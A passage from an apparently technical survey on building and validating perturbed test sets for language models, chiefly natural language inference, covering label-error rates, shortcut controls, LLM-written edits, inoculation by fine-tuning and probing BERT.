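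These three models date from 2024. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four other models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 100 problems with increasing amounts of irrelevant text. A language model checked that each addition was irrelevant. In this study, a model "collapses" when its score falls below 80% of its score on the unedited problems. GPT-4o-mini collapsed on the tests with extra context, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled them well. The standard is lenient, since Llama's fall from 95.0% to 78.0% in Qu and Gomes's test wouldn't count as a collapse. The threshold would be 76.0%.

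### Irrelevant rules in logic problems

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on logic problems, where a program can check whether an addition is irrelevant. Each problem gives some facts and rules, such as the rule that every student who has passed an exam and taken a course can graduate. The model has to say whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown.

The program adds up to 20 irrelevant rules. It either copies an existing rule and replaces one of its terms with a new one, or writes a new rule that links an existing term to new ones. In this kind of logic, an extra premise never invalidates a proof, so the labels "true" and "false" stay correct as long as the premises don't contradict each other. The label "unknown" could become wrong if a new rule supplies a missing step. DeepSeek-V3.2 translates each problem into English and back into logic, and the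 theorem prover Vampire then confirms the label. A hand check of 50 problems found no errors.

The table gives accuracy on 576 problems with different numbers of irrelevant rules.

| Model | None | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 92.4% | 91.0% | 89.8% |
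| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | 87.7% | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 79.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 62.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 68.1% | 60.9% | 54.7% |

Length doesn't seem to explain the losses. Twenty rules add about 600 tokens (words or parts of words) to a problem. When Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of placeholder text to the original problems, Qwen3-32B scored 75.7%, almost the same as without it. But placeholder text is easy to recognise and skip, so rules about an unrelated subject would have been a stricter control.

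Reasoning before answering greatly reduced the losses from irrelevant rules in two models. With twenty such rules added, GPT-5.4 lost about 13 points without reasoning and 2 with it, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost about 22 without reasoning and 3 with it. Qwen3-32B lost 26 points even though it also reasons. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was barely affected, making two mistakes in 576 problems without the extra rules and seven with twenty.

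## How often the computed answer is right

A computed label is useful only if competent readers would give the same answer, and every test set that takes its labels from a rule depends on this assumption. Li and colleagues state it explicitly for LIT. They assume that NLI follows the rules of logic completely, but they also give an example where their rule fails.

### How a label rule goes wrong

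Rules for different edits fail in much the same ways:

- The program picks the wrong sense of a word. Replacing *Jordan* with *Syria* should produce a contradiction, but Glockner and colleagues point out that it produces nonsense in a sentence about Michael Jordan.
- The new words don't go together. LIT's rule for swapping subject and object turned "The people look at the mountain" into "The mountain looks at the people". It is hard to say what would make this true, so any label is doubtful.
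- The new words fall outside the scope that the rule assumes. For MED, a crowd worker had to make *atmosphere* more specific in "The moon has no atmosphere", and wrote "The moon has no atmosphere, and the gravity force is too low". The computed label is entailment, because *atmosphere* is in a downward position. But *no* doesn't affect the added words, which make a new claim that the premise doesn't support.
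- The two sentences may describe different events, as in the example of boats sinking in the Pacific and the Atlantic.
- The rule ignores a fact about the world. LIT labels a past-tense premise and a future-tense hypothesis neutral, because events at different times usually don't affect each other. But "Alice died" contradicts "Alice will be eating".

A wrong word sense or an odd combination of words often makes the edited sentence sound unnatural, so a fluency check can catch it. Errors of scope, event or world knowledge can leave a fluent sentence with a wrong label. To find those errors, someone has to read both sentences and judge whether the second follows from the first.

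### What people found when they checked

The table compares the human checks of six test sets. The researchers asked different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable.

| Test set | Who judged what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms (Naik and colleagues) | three annotators, 100 pairs: is this a contradiction, and is it grammatical? | at least two said yes for 86% (contradiction) and 87% (grammatical) |
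| HELP (Yanaka and colleagues) | the researchers, 500 pairs: is this natural? | 146 unnatural (29%) |
| LIT (Li and colleagues) | three experts, 100 pairs: is the computed label right? | 79% agreement overall, 92% for label-preserving edits, 76% for label-changing ones |
| MED (Yanaka and colleagues) | three crowd workers per pair, 15,339 pairs: entailment, non-entailment or unnatural? | all three matched the computed label for 3,354 pairs (22%), at least two for 7,469 (49%) |
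| One-word replacements (Glockner and colleagues) | three crowd workers per pair, all pairs: same event, new information, ungrammatical? | the majority set the label; estimated human accuracy 94.1% |
| Sentence Smith (Li, Michail and colleagues) | two annotators, 200 pairs: has the meaning changed, and is the new sentence less fluent? | changed in 98% to 100%, less fluent in 34% to 45% |

Only the checks of the antonym set, LIT and MED compare a rule's label with people's judgment. The HELP figure measures naturalness. An unnatural pair can still have the right label, and some of the 354 natural pairs may have the wrong one. The Sentence Smith annotators judged only whether the meaning had changed. Replacing *dog* with *animal* changes the meaning, so it would pass this check even though it produces an entailment rather than the contradiction the test requires.

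For the antonym set, the two percentages imply that between 73% and 86% of pairs were both grammatical and correctly labelled, depending on how many pairs had both kinds of error. Naik and colleagues also wrote a rule for numbers, which changes a quantity or puts "more than" or "less than" in front of it. Annotators upheld 91% of its labels, compared with 86% for antonyms. With samples of 100, that difference could easily be chance.

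The LIT figures are less precise than they look, because the 92% for label-preserving edits depends on only about 20 of the 100 pairs. This follows from the overall figure of 79%, which is much closer to 76% than to 92%. A label-preserving edit also keeps any mistake in the original label. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy on SNLI at only 87.7%, so the rules for clefts and passives may add hardly any errors. Checking the same pairs before editing would have shown how many errors the rules added.

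The 76% for label-changing edits is due to an overly simple rule rather than bad grammar. For example, the rule would label "A woman may be riding a bike" neutral towards "There is a woman", though most readers would probably say that there is a woman. In a separate grammar check of 50 sentences per edit, most annotators accepted every sentence with *may*, every one in the future tense and 96% of those in the past tense.

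MED's 22% is not an estimate of how often the monotonicity calculus is right. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and some of them were hopeless. One replaced *Boston* with *yes* in "Tom doesn't live in Boston". The workers who checked the pairs could answer "unnatural", which counts as a failure to match, and the published counts don't separate these answers from real disagreement about the label. (The percentages in the table come from the counts, because some of the printed ones are wrong.)

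At least two workers matched the computed label for 56% of downward pairs but only 40% of upward ones, which is unexpected because downward inferences are supposed to be harder. Every hypothesis at this stage was more specific than its premise, so the computed label was entailment for downward pairs and non-entailment for upward ones. Pavlick and Callison-Burch found that people often judge that an added detail follows if it is typical or likely. Workers who did this would match the downward labels more often, even if they ignored polarity.

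Glockner and colleagues replaced the rule's labels with the workers' votes, so the 94.1% is little evidence of the rule's accuracy, but their counts allow a rough estimate. Categories in which most pairs are contradictions, such as antonyms and colours, contain 7,299 pairs, while the whole set has only 7,164 contradictions. At least 135 of those pairs, or about 2%, must have received a different label. The true number may be higher, but the rule seems to have done well on the pairs that survived the checks. The questions helped by settling cases like the two boats in advance. Workers had to assume a single event, and if they answered that the sentences described different events, the pair counted as a contradiction.

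### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a share *e* of a test's labels is wrong and a model scores *s*. Correcting the labels would change the result on those items only, so the score could rise or fall by at most *e*. The model's accuracy *a* on the corrected test must satisfy

*s* − *e* ≤ *a* ≤ *s* + *e*

On the antonym test, *e* is about 14%, so a perfect reader would score about 86%. The model whose mistakes Naik and colleagues had examined scored 15.1%. Even if every wrong label had counted against it, its accuracy would be at most 29%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Because *e* was estimated from a sample of 100, it could plausibly be as high as 22%. A perfect reader would still score 78%, so wrong labels can't explain a score of 15%.

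Errors in the computed answers matter much more for better models. BERT scored 64.6% on the same test, but because of these errors its true accuracy could be anywhere between 51% and 79%.

Wrong labels can also make a score too high. After training on LIT's edited items, RoBERTa scored about 99% on the simple label-changing edits, but people uphold only about 76% of such labels. In 100 items, readers would reject about 24 labels, and RoBERTa would have given at least 23 of those rejected answers, since it departed from the rule on only one item. It had learned the rule's labels, including the wrong ones, and would agree with readers on 75% to 77% of items. These numbers are rough because the 76% comes from only about 80 pairs and covers label-changing edits in general. But even if readers upheld 85% of the labels, RoBERTa would have followed the rule on at least 14 of the 15 they rejected.

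The formula's limits hold whichever items have wrong labels, but the errors probably favour some models. For example, a program may change *small* to *large* in a sentence about a dog and label the result a contradiction. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds a pair of opposites then scores higher on that item than one that answers "neutral" because the sentences could describe two different dogs.

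Wrong labels lower contrast consistency more than ordinary accuracy, because contrast consistency requires a model to get every item in a set right. If 14% of edited items have wrong labels, scattered at random, then about 55% of sets with four edited items have no wrong labels (0.86⁴ ≈ 0.55), and a perfect reader would score about 55%.

### Having people check every pair

The most direct remedy is to have people judge every pair and remove the bad ones, which is affordable. For MED, Yanaka and colleagues paid four cents per judgment, so three judgments of each pair cost about $1,840, or 55 cents for each pair on which all three workers matched the computed label, excluding the cost of writing the hypotheses.

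Keeping only the unanimous pairs tends to remove correct but difficult inferences, though, because these often confuse at least one of the three crowd workers. In their paper on HELP, Yanaka and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people also struggled with some inferences involving downward positions and *or*. MED partly makes up for this by including 1,314 items from linguistics papers and older test sets, which didn't need the crowd workers' agreement.

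Three people can agree on a wrong label. All the workers appear to have accepted the computed label, entailment, for the pair about the moon's gravity. They were supposed to accept a hypothesis only if it is true in any situation the premise describes, but they may have accepted this one because they knew it is true of the actual moon.

Filtering sentences automatically leaves fewer for people to check. Glockner and colleagues discarded a sentence if the replacement created a two-word phrase that occurred fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. This removes phrases such as *Michael Syria*, but it favours common ones. They then dropped any remaining sentence pair that at least one worker called ungrammatical.

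### Theorem provers

A theorem prover such as Vampire checks only formulas, so it can't detect when a formula misrepresents the English sentence, as the example of *few* showed. If the program takes the premise that all water is a facility from WordNet, the prover will accept the inference from water to facility in the whisky sentence. It would reject LIT's label for "Alice died" and "Alice will be eating" only if someone thought to add a premise that dead people don't eat.

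Provers are therefore good for checking arithmetic with polarity signs but poor for checking word senses or events. They work best when the program generates its sentences from a small grammar, because the formulas and sentences then come from the same source. Translating naturally written text into logic can introduce more errors than the label rule does.

### Inference models as filters

An NLI model can check labels with almost no effort. Sentence Smith keeps an edited sentence only if such a model gives contradiction a probability above 90%. But the filter is the same general kind of model that many of these tests examine. If it makes systematic mistakes, it will remove correct items and keep faulty ones.

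In an extreme case, filtering can leave most of the labels wrong. Suppose a program makes 1,000 hypernym edits under *not*, with only two possible labels, and gets 860 of the labels right. The filter is BERT trained on SNLI, which was right on 2.2% of MoNLI's negated items. If it keeps only the edits whose labels it agrees with, it would keep about 19 of the 860 correct labels and about 137 of the 140 wrong ones, raising the share of wrong labels from 14% to 88%. Current models would do much better, but a filter is still least reliable on the inferences that the test set is meant to examine.

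Sentence Smith avoids part of the problem because it tests embedding models, not NLI models. Work with language models is often more circular. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) notes that researchers increasingly use the same language models to write edited examples and to judge whether the label has changed. A model that misinterprets *few* when writing a sentence will probably make the same mistake when judging the result.

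*UNMASK* (2026) reports a rare human check of edits accepted by a language-model filter. Its method tests whether a text classifier relies on a suspected shortcut by removing the shortcut from a text without changing the correct label. A graduate-level reviewer read 100 accepted edits and found that the original label was still correct for 49 of 50 online comments but only 45 of 50 NLI items. Most of the errors were entailments or contradictions that had become neutral. With one reviewer and 50 items, the 90% rate for NLI is imprecise (anything from about 79% to 96% is plausible), and it isn't obviously better than the 86% that Naik and colleagues got with no filter.

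Filters work better when the edit itself makes a label error unlikely. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) replaces a word shared by the premise and hypothesis with the same new word in both, which normally preserves the label. Language models trained to fill in blanks generate the candidate replacements. The program keeps a candidate only if it has the same part of speech as the old word, is at least as probable in its place and doesn't already occur in the sentences. Between 10% and 30% of the candidates pass these filters.

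After human checks of the first 300 examples, the researchers stopped using BART, one of the five kinds of model, because it had contributed disproportionately to the bad replacements. In a later sample of 100 items from each of three datasets, 91% to 100% were good, and none had a changed label. By comparison, they cite an error rate of about 44% for an earlier set of automatic paraphrases. One of the researchers checked the later sample knowing what the labels were supposed to be, so an independent check might find a few more errors.

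The filter could miss an error when the premise is "Two poodles and a boy swim" and the hypothesis is "Only one boy swims". Replacing *boy* with *dog* in both turns the entailment into a contradiction, because the poodles are dogs too. The filter would block *poodle*, which is already in the premise, but it has no information that a poodle is a dog.

Zgreabăn and colleagues also checked for one kind of circularity and found that an NLI model's score did not depend on which language model had suggested the replacements, even if the two models shared an architecture. This is reassuring about the choice of words, but circularity may still be a problem for filters that judge labels, where shared mistakes have a more direct effect.

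### Language models as editors

A language model can write the edited sentence instead of just checking it. This solves most grammar problems and lets a researcher edit nearly any sentence, but the researcher loses some control over what changes.

In *Tailor*, Ross, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to keep that control. Their program assigns codes to the verb and to the role of each phrase (who acts, who is acted on, where, when and so on). The user then changes these codes, and a generator based on the language model T5 writes a sentence to match. For example, a user can put "In the operation room, the doctor comforted the athlete" in the present tense, make it passive, or have the athlete comfort the doctor.

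The generator doesn't always follow the codes. In a test with random changes, it produced the requested tense 80% of the time, the requested role for a phrase 71% of the time and the requested wording 65% of the time. Some of the random combinations were impossible, so it should do better with sensible requests. The figures are uncertain because a program did the scoring, and its results agreed only moderately with a hand check (a correlation of 0.49).

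Two of the researchers tested whether Tailor could help people write contrast sets, using 100 items from each of four tasks. They counted an item as a success if at least one new version changed the correct answer and needed no more than minor fixes. The success rates ranged from 65% to 82%, and for the task with 65% they could choose from ten versions of each sentence. These rates measure something different from the 86% for antonym labels, because Tailor doesn't compute the new answer and a person has to supply it.

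*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* lets Gemini 1.5 Pro choose each edit, and Gemini wrote the 3,000 items in 90 minutes. It could edit every item it received, whereas LIT's grammar could transform only about 20% of SNLI pairs. But nobody recorded the type of each edit, so a low score doesn't show whether the tested model has trouble with negation, numbers or something else.

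The author read 300 of the items and judged the quality high enough to make an automatic check unnecessary, but didn't publish an error rate, so the main result is hard to interpret. A small model, ELECTRA, scored 89.0% on the ordinary SNLI test and 83.2% on the new items. If the rate of wrong labels were 6 percentage points higher in the new set than in the old one, that could account for the whole difference. ELECTRA scored 85.0% on a second model-written set in the study. At least one label in that set is debatable. The premise is that the boys are playing with Legos, and "The boys are developing their spatial reasoning skills" is labeled neutral, but many people would say it follows.

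*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* describes a related set of model-written items that removes some of the artifacts in SNLI. Phrases such as *nobody is*, which almost always came with one label in the original data, come with entailment and contradiction equally often in the new set. A program can verify this balance by counting, but it can't verify that the new labels are right that way.

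### Synonyms that damage the question

Kostić and colleagues don't report a human check of whether their edits preserved the meaning. On MMLU, synonyms lowered models' scores by 7.7 points and structural changes lowered them by 1.6, but at least some of the synonyms damaged the answers, as in the Maslow question.

Their results on SQuAD, a test where models copy the answer out of a passage, suggest that damaged answers explain part of the gap. For SQuAD, they prompted the editing model to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. Synonyms lowered F1 by 3.4 points and structural changes lowered it by 2.7. The large advantage for structural changes nearly disappeared when the answer was protected, but this isn't proof because the tasks differ in other ways.

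Damaged questions could also explain why larger models lost more points on MMLU, a result that Kostić and colleagues take as evidence that size doesn't make models more robust. If the synonyms ruined one question in six, leaving models to guess among the four options, a model that scored 86% before would lose about 10 points and one that scored 39% would lose about 2. The stronger model would lose more because it had answered more of the ruined questions correctly. The actual losses were 9.7 points for GPT-OSS-120b, which started at 86.1%, and 2.7 for the second-smallest Gemma model, which started at 38.8%. Real sensitivity to wording could produce a similar pattern, and only a human check of the edited questions could separate the two explanations.

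### Measuring each edit

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) treats the preservation of meaning as something to measure. Perturber is a program from IBM Research with 68 edits, such as typos, extra spaces, WordNet synonyms and paraphrases. Each call applies exactly one edit. A rule-based edit always gives the same output for the same input and settings, so two research groups can be sure they ran the same test. Edits that use a language model don't have this guarantee.

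Tran used Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether 313 edited texts still meant the same as the originals. The model classified the meaning as unchanged for all formatting and padding edits, but for only 74% of word-level edits, which include synonyms. For edits intended to change the content, the average was 15%. The exercise also uncovered two faults in the program.

These numbers deserve little weight because they come from only six original texts, and the judge made at least one strange decision, accepting a rewrite that begins "Why did the capital of France" as equivalent to "What is the capital of France". Perturber has no hypernym or antonym edits and no rules for changing a label, but its approach would suit them well. Publishing the rate of correct labels for each edit would let other researchers work out how far off a score could be.

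### Coverage against control

The table compares the editors by what they control and how their makers checked them.

| Editor | What determines the edit | What determines the label | Published check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | a rule | a rule | experts uphold 76% to 92% of labels |
| Tailor | codes chosen by the user, which the generator may not follow | a person | 65% to 82% of items produce a usable edit |
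| Gemini contrast sets | the language model | the label requested in the prompt | 300 items read, no error rate |
| Kostić and colleagues' synonyms | the language model | the original answer | none reported |
| Perturber | a rule, or a language model for some edits | the original answer | a language model accepts 74% of word-level edits |

A language model is better for generating a large, varied set of fluent items. A rule is usually better for testing whether a model handles *no* correctly or classes a dog as an animal, even if the rule produces about as many errors, because it makes the same mistake every time. Once somebody notices that the rule treats *water* as a facility, they can block that replacement and regenerate the whole set. A language model's mistakes are scattered, and a new version may make different ones.

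Rules can also be combined with a language model. A rule can choose the word, the replacement and the label, and the model can check whether the word sense fits and correct the article or word ending. A program can then compare the original and edited sentences word by word and reject any edit that made changes elsewhere. People still need to check a sample of the labels, preferably without seeing the computed answers. The sample should preferably include some unedited pairs, to measure how often readers disagree with the original labels.

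## What the edits control for and what a score on them shows

A model can give the right answer to a correctly labelled item for the wrong reason. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested MultiNLI for two cues that make this possible. A classifier given only the sentence lengths chose the right label 41.3% of the time, about 6 points better than always guessing the most common label. Given only the hypothesis, RoBERTa reached 60.4%, while weaker models in earlier studies had reached 52% to 55%. A hypothesis-only check with a weak classifier can therefore miss cues that a better model would use.

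### Shortcuts that careful pairing removes

In ordinary NLI data, sentence pairs that share most of their words are often entailments. In MoNLI, the hand-edited set of hypernym items, the sentences of every pair differ in one word and exactly half of the pairs are entailments. Word overlap is the same throughout, so it can't predict the label. A model that relies on overlap will give the same answer every time and score 50%.

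Using each sentence once as premise and once as hypothesis controls for cues in the words that the two sentences share. "The three children are not holding plants" entails the same sentence with *flowers*, and the swapped pair is neutral, so *children*, *holding* and *not* each occur once with each label. The edited word is still a cue, because the hypothesis with *plants* is neutral and the one with *flowers* is an entailment. A classifier that never saw the premise could learn that general words after *not* go with "neutral". A chain of three words, such as *poodle*, *dog* and *animal*, removes this cue for the middle word. "A child saw a dog" follows from "A child saw a poodle" but not from "A child saw an animal", so the same hypothesis occurs with both labels.

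Unfamiliar vocabulary is easier to exclude. The replacement words in MoNLI all occur in SNLI's training data, so none of them are new to a model trained on SNLI. When a language model's training text isn't public, researchers can't check this and can only choose common words.

A model could also memorise word pairs, so Geiger and colleagues kept the edited words in the training and test items separate. Their control runs indicate that the models' knowledge of the new words came from the large amounts of ordinary text behind BERT's pretraining and ESIM's ready-made word vectors. With no SNLI training, BERT still scored 96.7% on the negated test items and ESIM scored 98.0%. When the researchers also removed the pretraining and the word vectors, the scores fell to 62.3% and 35.5%.

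Sentence length may have remained a cue despite these controls and helped BERT score above chance, at 62.3%. BERT splits uncommon words into pieces, and specific words are often less common than general ones, so the sentence with the specific word may tend to be longer in BERT's input.

Instead of editing the test, researchers can train the model to ignore a shortcut, but this can make other shortcuts worse. Liu and colleagues trained BERT to discount examples that word overlap alone could solve. Its accuracy rose from 63.8% to as much as 71.0% on HANS, which pairs sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning, such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge". On a set of items that contradict common surface cues, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.1%. One attempt to discount overlap, length and hypothesis cues together lowered the HANS score to 54.6%.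 A model may therefore score higher on a test that controls only one shortcut by switching to another.

### Shortcuts that the edits introduce

Rule-based edits can leave traces of their own. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found a clear case in the number test of Naik and colleagues, where the program changes a quantity or adds "more than" or "less than". Three rules that never compare two numbers get 82% of its 7,596 items right:

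1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment".

The second rule alone is right for 2,532 of the 2,664 items it covers. The test has equal numbers of items with each label, so balancing the labels does not prevent such a rule from working if the program makes a different kind of edit for each label.

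The antonym test from the same suite has the opposite problem. All of its items are labeled "contradiction", so a model can pass by always giving that answer.

If a program adds modifiers only in upward positions, every longer hypothesis is neutral, so a model can predict the label from length alone. Odd wording is harder to remove. If a model gets "A child saw a small entity" wrong, the researcher needs to test it on an equally odd sentence with an obvious answer to find out whether the oddness caused the mistake.

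An edit can also restrict the test to certain sentences. LIT could transform only about a fifth of ordinary NLI pairs, probably the simpler ones, and results on simple sentences may not carry over to complicated ones. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) trained BERT on pairs such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". Models trained on simple or complicated examples both did well on simple sentences, but the one trained on simple examples did worse than the other on complicated sentences.

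### Crossing the direction of the edit with polarity

The most effective control for modifier and hypernym edits is to make every edit in both directions and in both upward and downward positions. The next table does this for *brown*, which makes a phrase longer and more specific, and for *or a cat*, which makes it longer and more general. It shows whether three shortcuts give the right answer:

- *Length*: answer "neutral" if the hypothesis is longer than the premise and "entailment" if it is shorter.
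- *Negation*: answer "neutral" if the sentences contain *no* and "entailment" if they don't.
- *Length and negation*: use the length shortcut, but give the opposite answer if the sentences contain *no*.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Length | Negation | Length and negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child saw a brown dog | A child saw a dog | entailment | right | right | right |
| A child saw a dog | A child saw a brown dog | neutral | right | wrong | right |
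| No child saw a brown dog | No child saw a dog | neutral | wrong | right | right |
| No child saw a dog | No child saw a brown dog | entailment | wrong | wrong | right |
| A child saw a dog | A child saw a dog or a cat | entailment | wrong | right | wrong |
| A child saw a dog or a cat | A child saw a dog | neutral | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| No child saw a dog | No child saw a dog or a cat | neutral | right | right | wrong |
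| No child saw a dog or a cat | No child saw a dog | entailment | right | wrong | wrong |

Each shortcut gets a different set of four items right out of eight, the same score as guessing, so a model's pattern of errors indicates which one it is using. A common overlap shortcut, answering "entailment" when the hypothesis contains no new words, gives the same answers here as the length shortcut.

The length shortcut gets the first two items right, so a test with only upward positions and adjectives can't detect it. The combined shortcut gets the first four right, so even a test with both polarities can detect it only if some edits, such as adding *or*, make a phrase longer but not more specific.

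### From a lower score to a missing ability

Suppose a model scores 90% on ordinary items and 60% after an edit, and a researcher concludes that it lacks the ability the edit tests. This conclusion needs four premises:

1. The gold labels are right.
2. The edit changed only the feature under test.
3. The model had a fair chance to learn the feature.
4. No shortcut predicts the same errors.

Checking a sample of labels by hand gives an upper limit on how much of the fall in score could come from wrong labels. A harder objection to answer is that the model may be doing a slightly different task. It may judge what is likely, as people did with sandy beaches, even if it could apply the strict rule when asked. The prompt can reduce this problem by stating that only what must be true counts, and the test can leave out items on which careful readers disagree with the rule.

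An edit almost never changes only one feature. Replacing *dog* with *animal* also changes the article, the frequency of the word and perhaps how natural the sentence sounds. But a researcher can measure these side effects with a control edit. If the model scores 90% on the originals, 85% after a synonym replacement and 60% after an antonym replacement, then about 5 of the 30 points lost with antonyms come from replacing a word at all, and the other 25 need another explanation. This assumes that the synonyms fit their sentences about as well as the antonyms do. Qu and Gomes used filler clauses in maths problems as the same kind of control.

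#### A fair chance to learn

BERT failed on MoNLI's negated items after training on SNLI, but perhaps no model could have learned the rule from the few SNLI examples with negation in both sentences. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) gives a precise standard for whether a training set is fair. It treats a task as a tree of small functions, each of which works on the results of the functions below it. A training set is fair if every function receives every possible input at least once. A simple learner could then solve the whole task, including unseen items, by memorising each function's output for each input.

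The smallest example has eight logical sentences of the form "if *P* then *Q*", where each part is true or false and the second part may contain *not*. Four well-chosen sentences are enough for training because they cover all four combinations of true and false for "if… then" and both inputs for *not*. The learner can then work out the remaining four.

Conventional neural networks still failed on much larger NLI datasets that met this standard. Only networks designed to combine the premise and hypothesis piece by piece did well, though they still made mistakes. But the standard assumes a simple learner that is given the correct result at every step of the tree, and Geiger and colleagues gave the networks this information too. Ordinary NLI data has only the final label, so a model can fail because the intermediate results are missing, even when the dataset contains all the right examples.

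Even a model that has learned the feature may not show it in an unfamiliar task. *ScoNe* (She et al., 2023) tested InstructGPT, a 2022 model, on negation in two formats. On NLI questions with worked examples, the model was right on 69% of the items where a single negation reversed the answer. The other format was continuing short stories. In one, Glen is not a fan of learning maths and finds out that his new school requires a calculus course, so a coherent continuation depends on understanding *not*. InstructGPT's continuations were acceptable 92% of the time without worked examples and 95% with them. The stories may have been easier in other ways, but the result suggests that the NLI mistakes did not come from a general inability to understand negation.

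#### Comparing the errors with those of a shortcut

A shortcut can make a general weakness look like a specific one. Before any extra training, the BERT model that Rozen and colleagues tested answered "entailment" to almost every pair of sentences about baking, lending and giving. It was right on 99.9% of the entailments and 2.3% of the contradictions, for an overall score of 50.8%. The two sentences in each pair share most of their words, and a model that relies on this overlap would make the same errors with any verb. The low score therefore doesn't show a specific problem with the grammar of these verbs.

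Researchers can't rule out every possible shortcut, but they can work out which items each plausible shortcut would get wrong and compare those with the model's mistakes. ScoNe makes this possible for negation by turning each of MoNLI's 1,202 negated items into six versions. A negation affects the edited word in some versions ("The cowboy did not fall off a horse") but not in others ("The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse"). The table gives the accuracy of two models and of an imaginary one that ignores negation. DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, was trained on ordinary NLI data and MoNLI. InstructGPT was given worked examples and reasoned step by step.

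| Negations in each sentence | DeBERTa | InstructGPT | Ignoring negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 99% | 100% |
| One, not affecting the word | 87.5% | 97% | 100% |
| Two, neither affecting the word | 99.5% | 98% | 100% |
| Two, both affecting the word | 8.9% | 89% | 100% |
| One, affecting the word | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| Two, one of them affecting the word | 100% | 43% | 0% |

InstructGPT's overall accuracy of 82% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that ignored negation would score 67%, and InstructGPT did worst on the versions where such a model would fail. It didn't ignore negation completely, or it would have scored close to zero on the last two rows.

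DeBERTa made a different mistake. Its scores fit the rule "reverse the answer if any negation affects the word", which is wrong when two negations cancel. BERT behaved in much the same way after training on HELP. MoNLI has no items with two negations that affect the word, so this rule gets every item right, and a perfect score can't distinguish it from the correct rule. For the same reason, MoNLI isn't enough to teach the difference by the fairness standard. After training on ScoNe as well, DeBERTa scored 100% on all six versions.

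### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed a direct way to test whether a model failed for lack of suitable training data. They take a model that does badly on an edited test set, train it further on a small number of edited items, and test it again on both the edited and the original data. They call this inoculation, by analogy with exposing a patient to a small amount of a disease. There are three main outcomes:

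- The model improves on the edited items and still does well on the original data. The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind.
- Neither score changes. The model itself probably has trouble with these items.
- The score on the original data falls. The two datasets probably conflict in some way, for example because one of them has artifacts that the other lacks.

They tried it on two older models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, with five of the tests by Naik and colleagues.

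| Test | Effect on the edited items | Accuracy on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| "And true is true" or "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM recovers over 90% of its loss after 100 examples | stays high |
| Spelling errors, or "and true is true" five times in the premise | little improvement | unchanged |
| Numbers | ESIM recovers its whole loss after 100 examples, Decomposable Attention after 750 | falls substantially |

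The hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MultiNLI, so the models needed very little new data to cope with the added phrases. The result for numbers is suspicious because Liu and colleagues doubt that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples. The model had probably learned something like the three rules that solve 82% of the test. The team left out the antonym test because all of its labels are "contradiction", so further training would only teach a model to give that answer.

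A good result after inoculation can mean that the model has learned the test set rather than the ability. Naik and colleagues had already found that a network trained to cope with "and false is not true" failed on "and green is not red". Rozen and colleagues tested this more systematically with their own number test, in which "more than 7 years" entails "more than 2 years". BERT did well after about 10,000 training examples, which by the original method would point to a gap in MultiNLI. But when all the training numbers were between 30 and 49, BERT stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples, so it had probably memorised how particular numbers compare.

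Rozen and colleagues conclude that the model has an inherent weakness. This may go too far, since a model can fit a training set with only twenty different numbers without learning a general rule. Their method is still an improvement, because it separates the training and test items along a stated dimension, such as the range of numbers or the complexity of the sentence. MoNLI does the same for vocabulary by using separate word lists. After Geiger and colleagues inoculated the models with MoNLI's negated items, BERT kept its accuracy on SNLI but ESIM did not.

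Lower accuracy on the original data seems to be common. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that further training helped RoBERTa with edited items about the contents of tables, but lowered its accuracy on the original test sets. The model may have relied on artifacts in the original data that did not work in the edited items.

### Looking for the rule inside BERT

High scores on a well-controlled test are good evidence that a model gives the right answers, but they don't establish how it finds them. She et al. describe two programs that ScoNe scores could not distinguish, because both would get every item right. One records separately whether each negation affects the edited word, and the other counts the negations that do.

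For MoNLI, a short program is enough:

1. Find out whether the edit made the word more general or more specific.
2. If the sentences contain *not*, reverse the result.
3. Give the answer.

Geiger and colleagues looked for the result of step 1 inside the BERT model they had trained further on negated items. BERT has 12 layers, and in each layer it represents every word as a list of 768 numbers. They searched the lists from every layer for the two edited words and for a marker at the start of the input, 36 lists in total. BERT uses the marker's last list to give its answer.

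They first used *probes*, small classifiers that try to predict a piece of information from the numbers in one place. A probe can succeed by memorising its examples, so they also trained probes on random labels and looked for places where a probe did well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. By this standard, the direction of the edit was present everywhere except in the marker's first two layers, and the final answer was present everywhere except in its first four. So the marker seems to carry the direction of the edit in layers 3 and 4, before it carries the answer, which is the order in which the program works. But a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it.

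#### Swapping internal states

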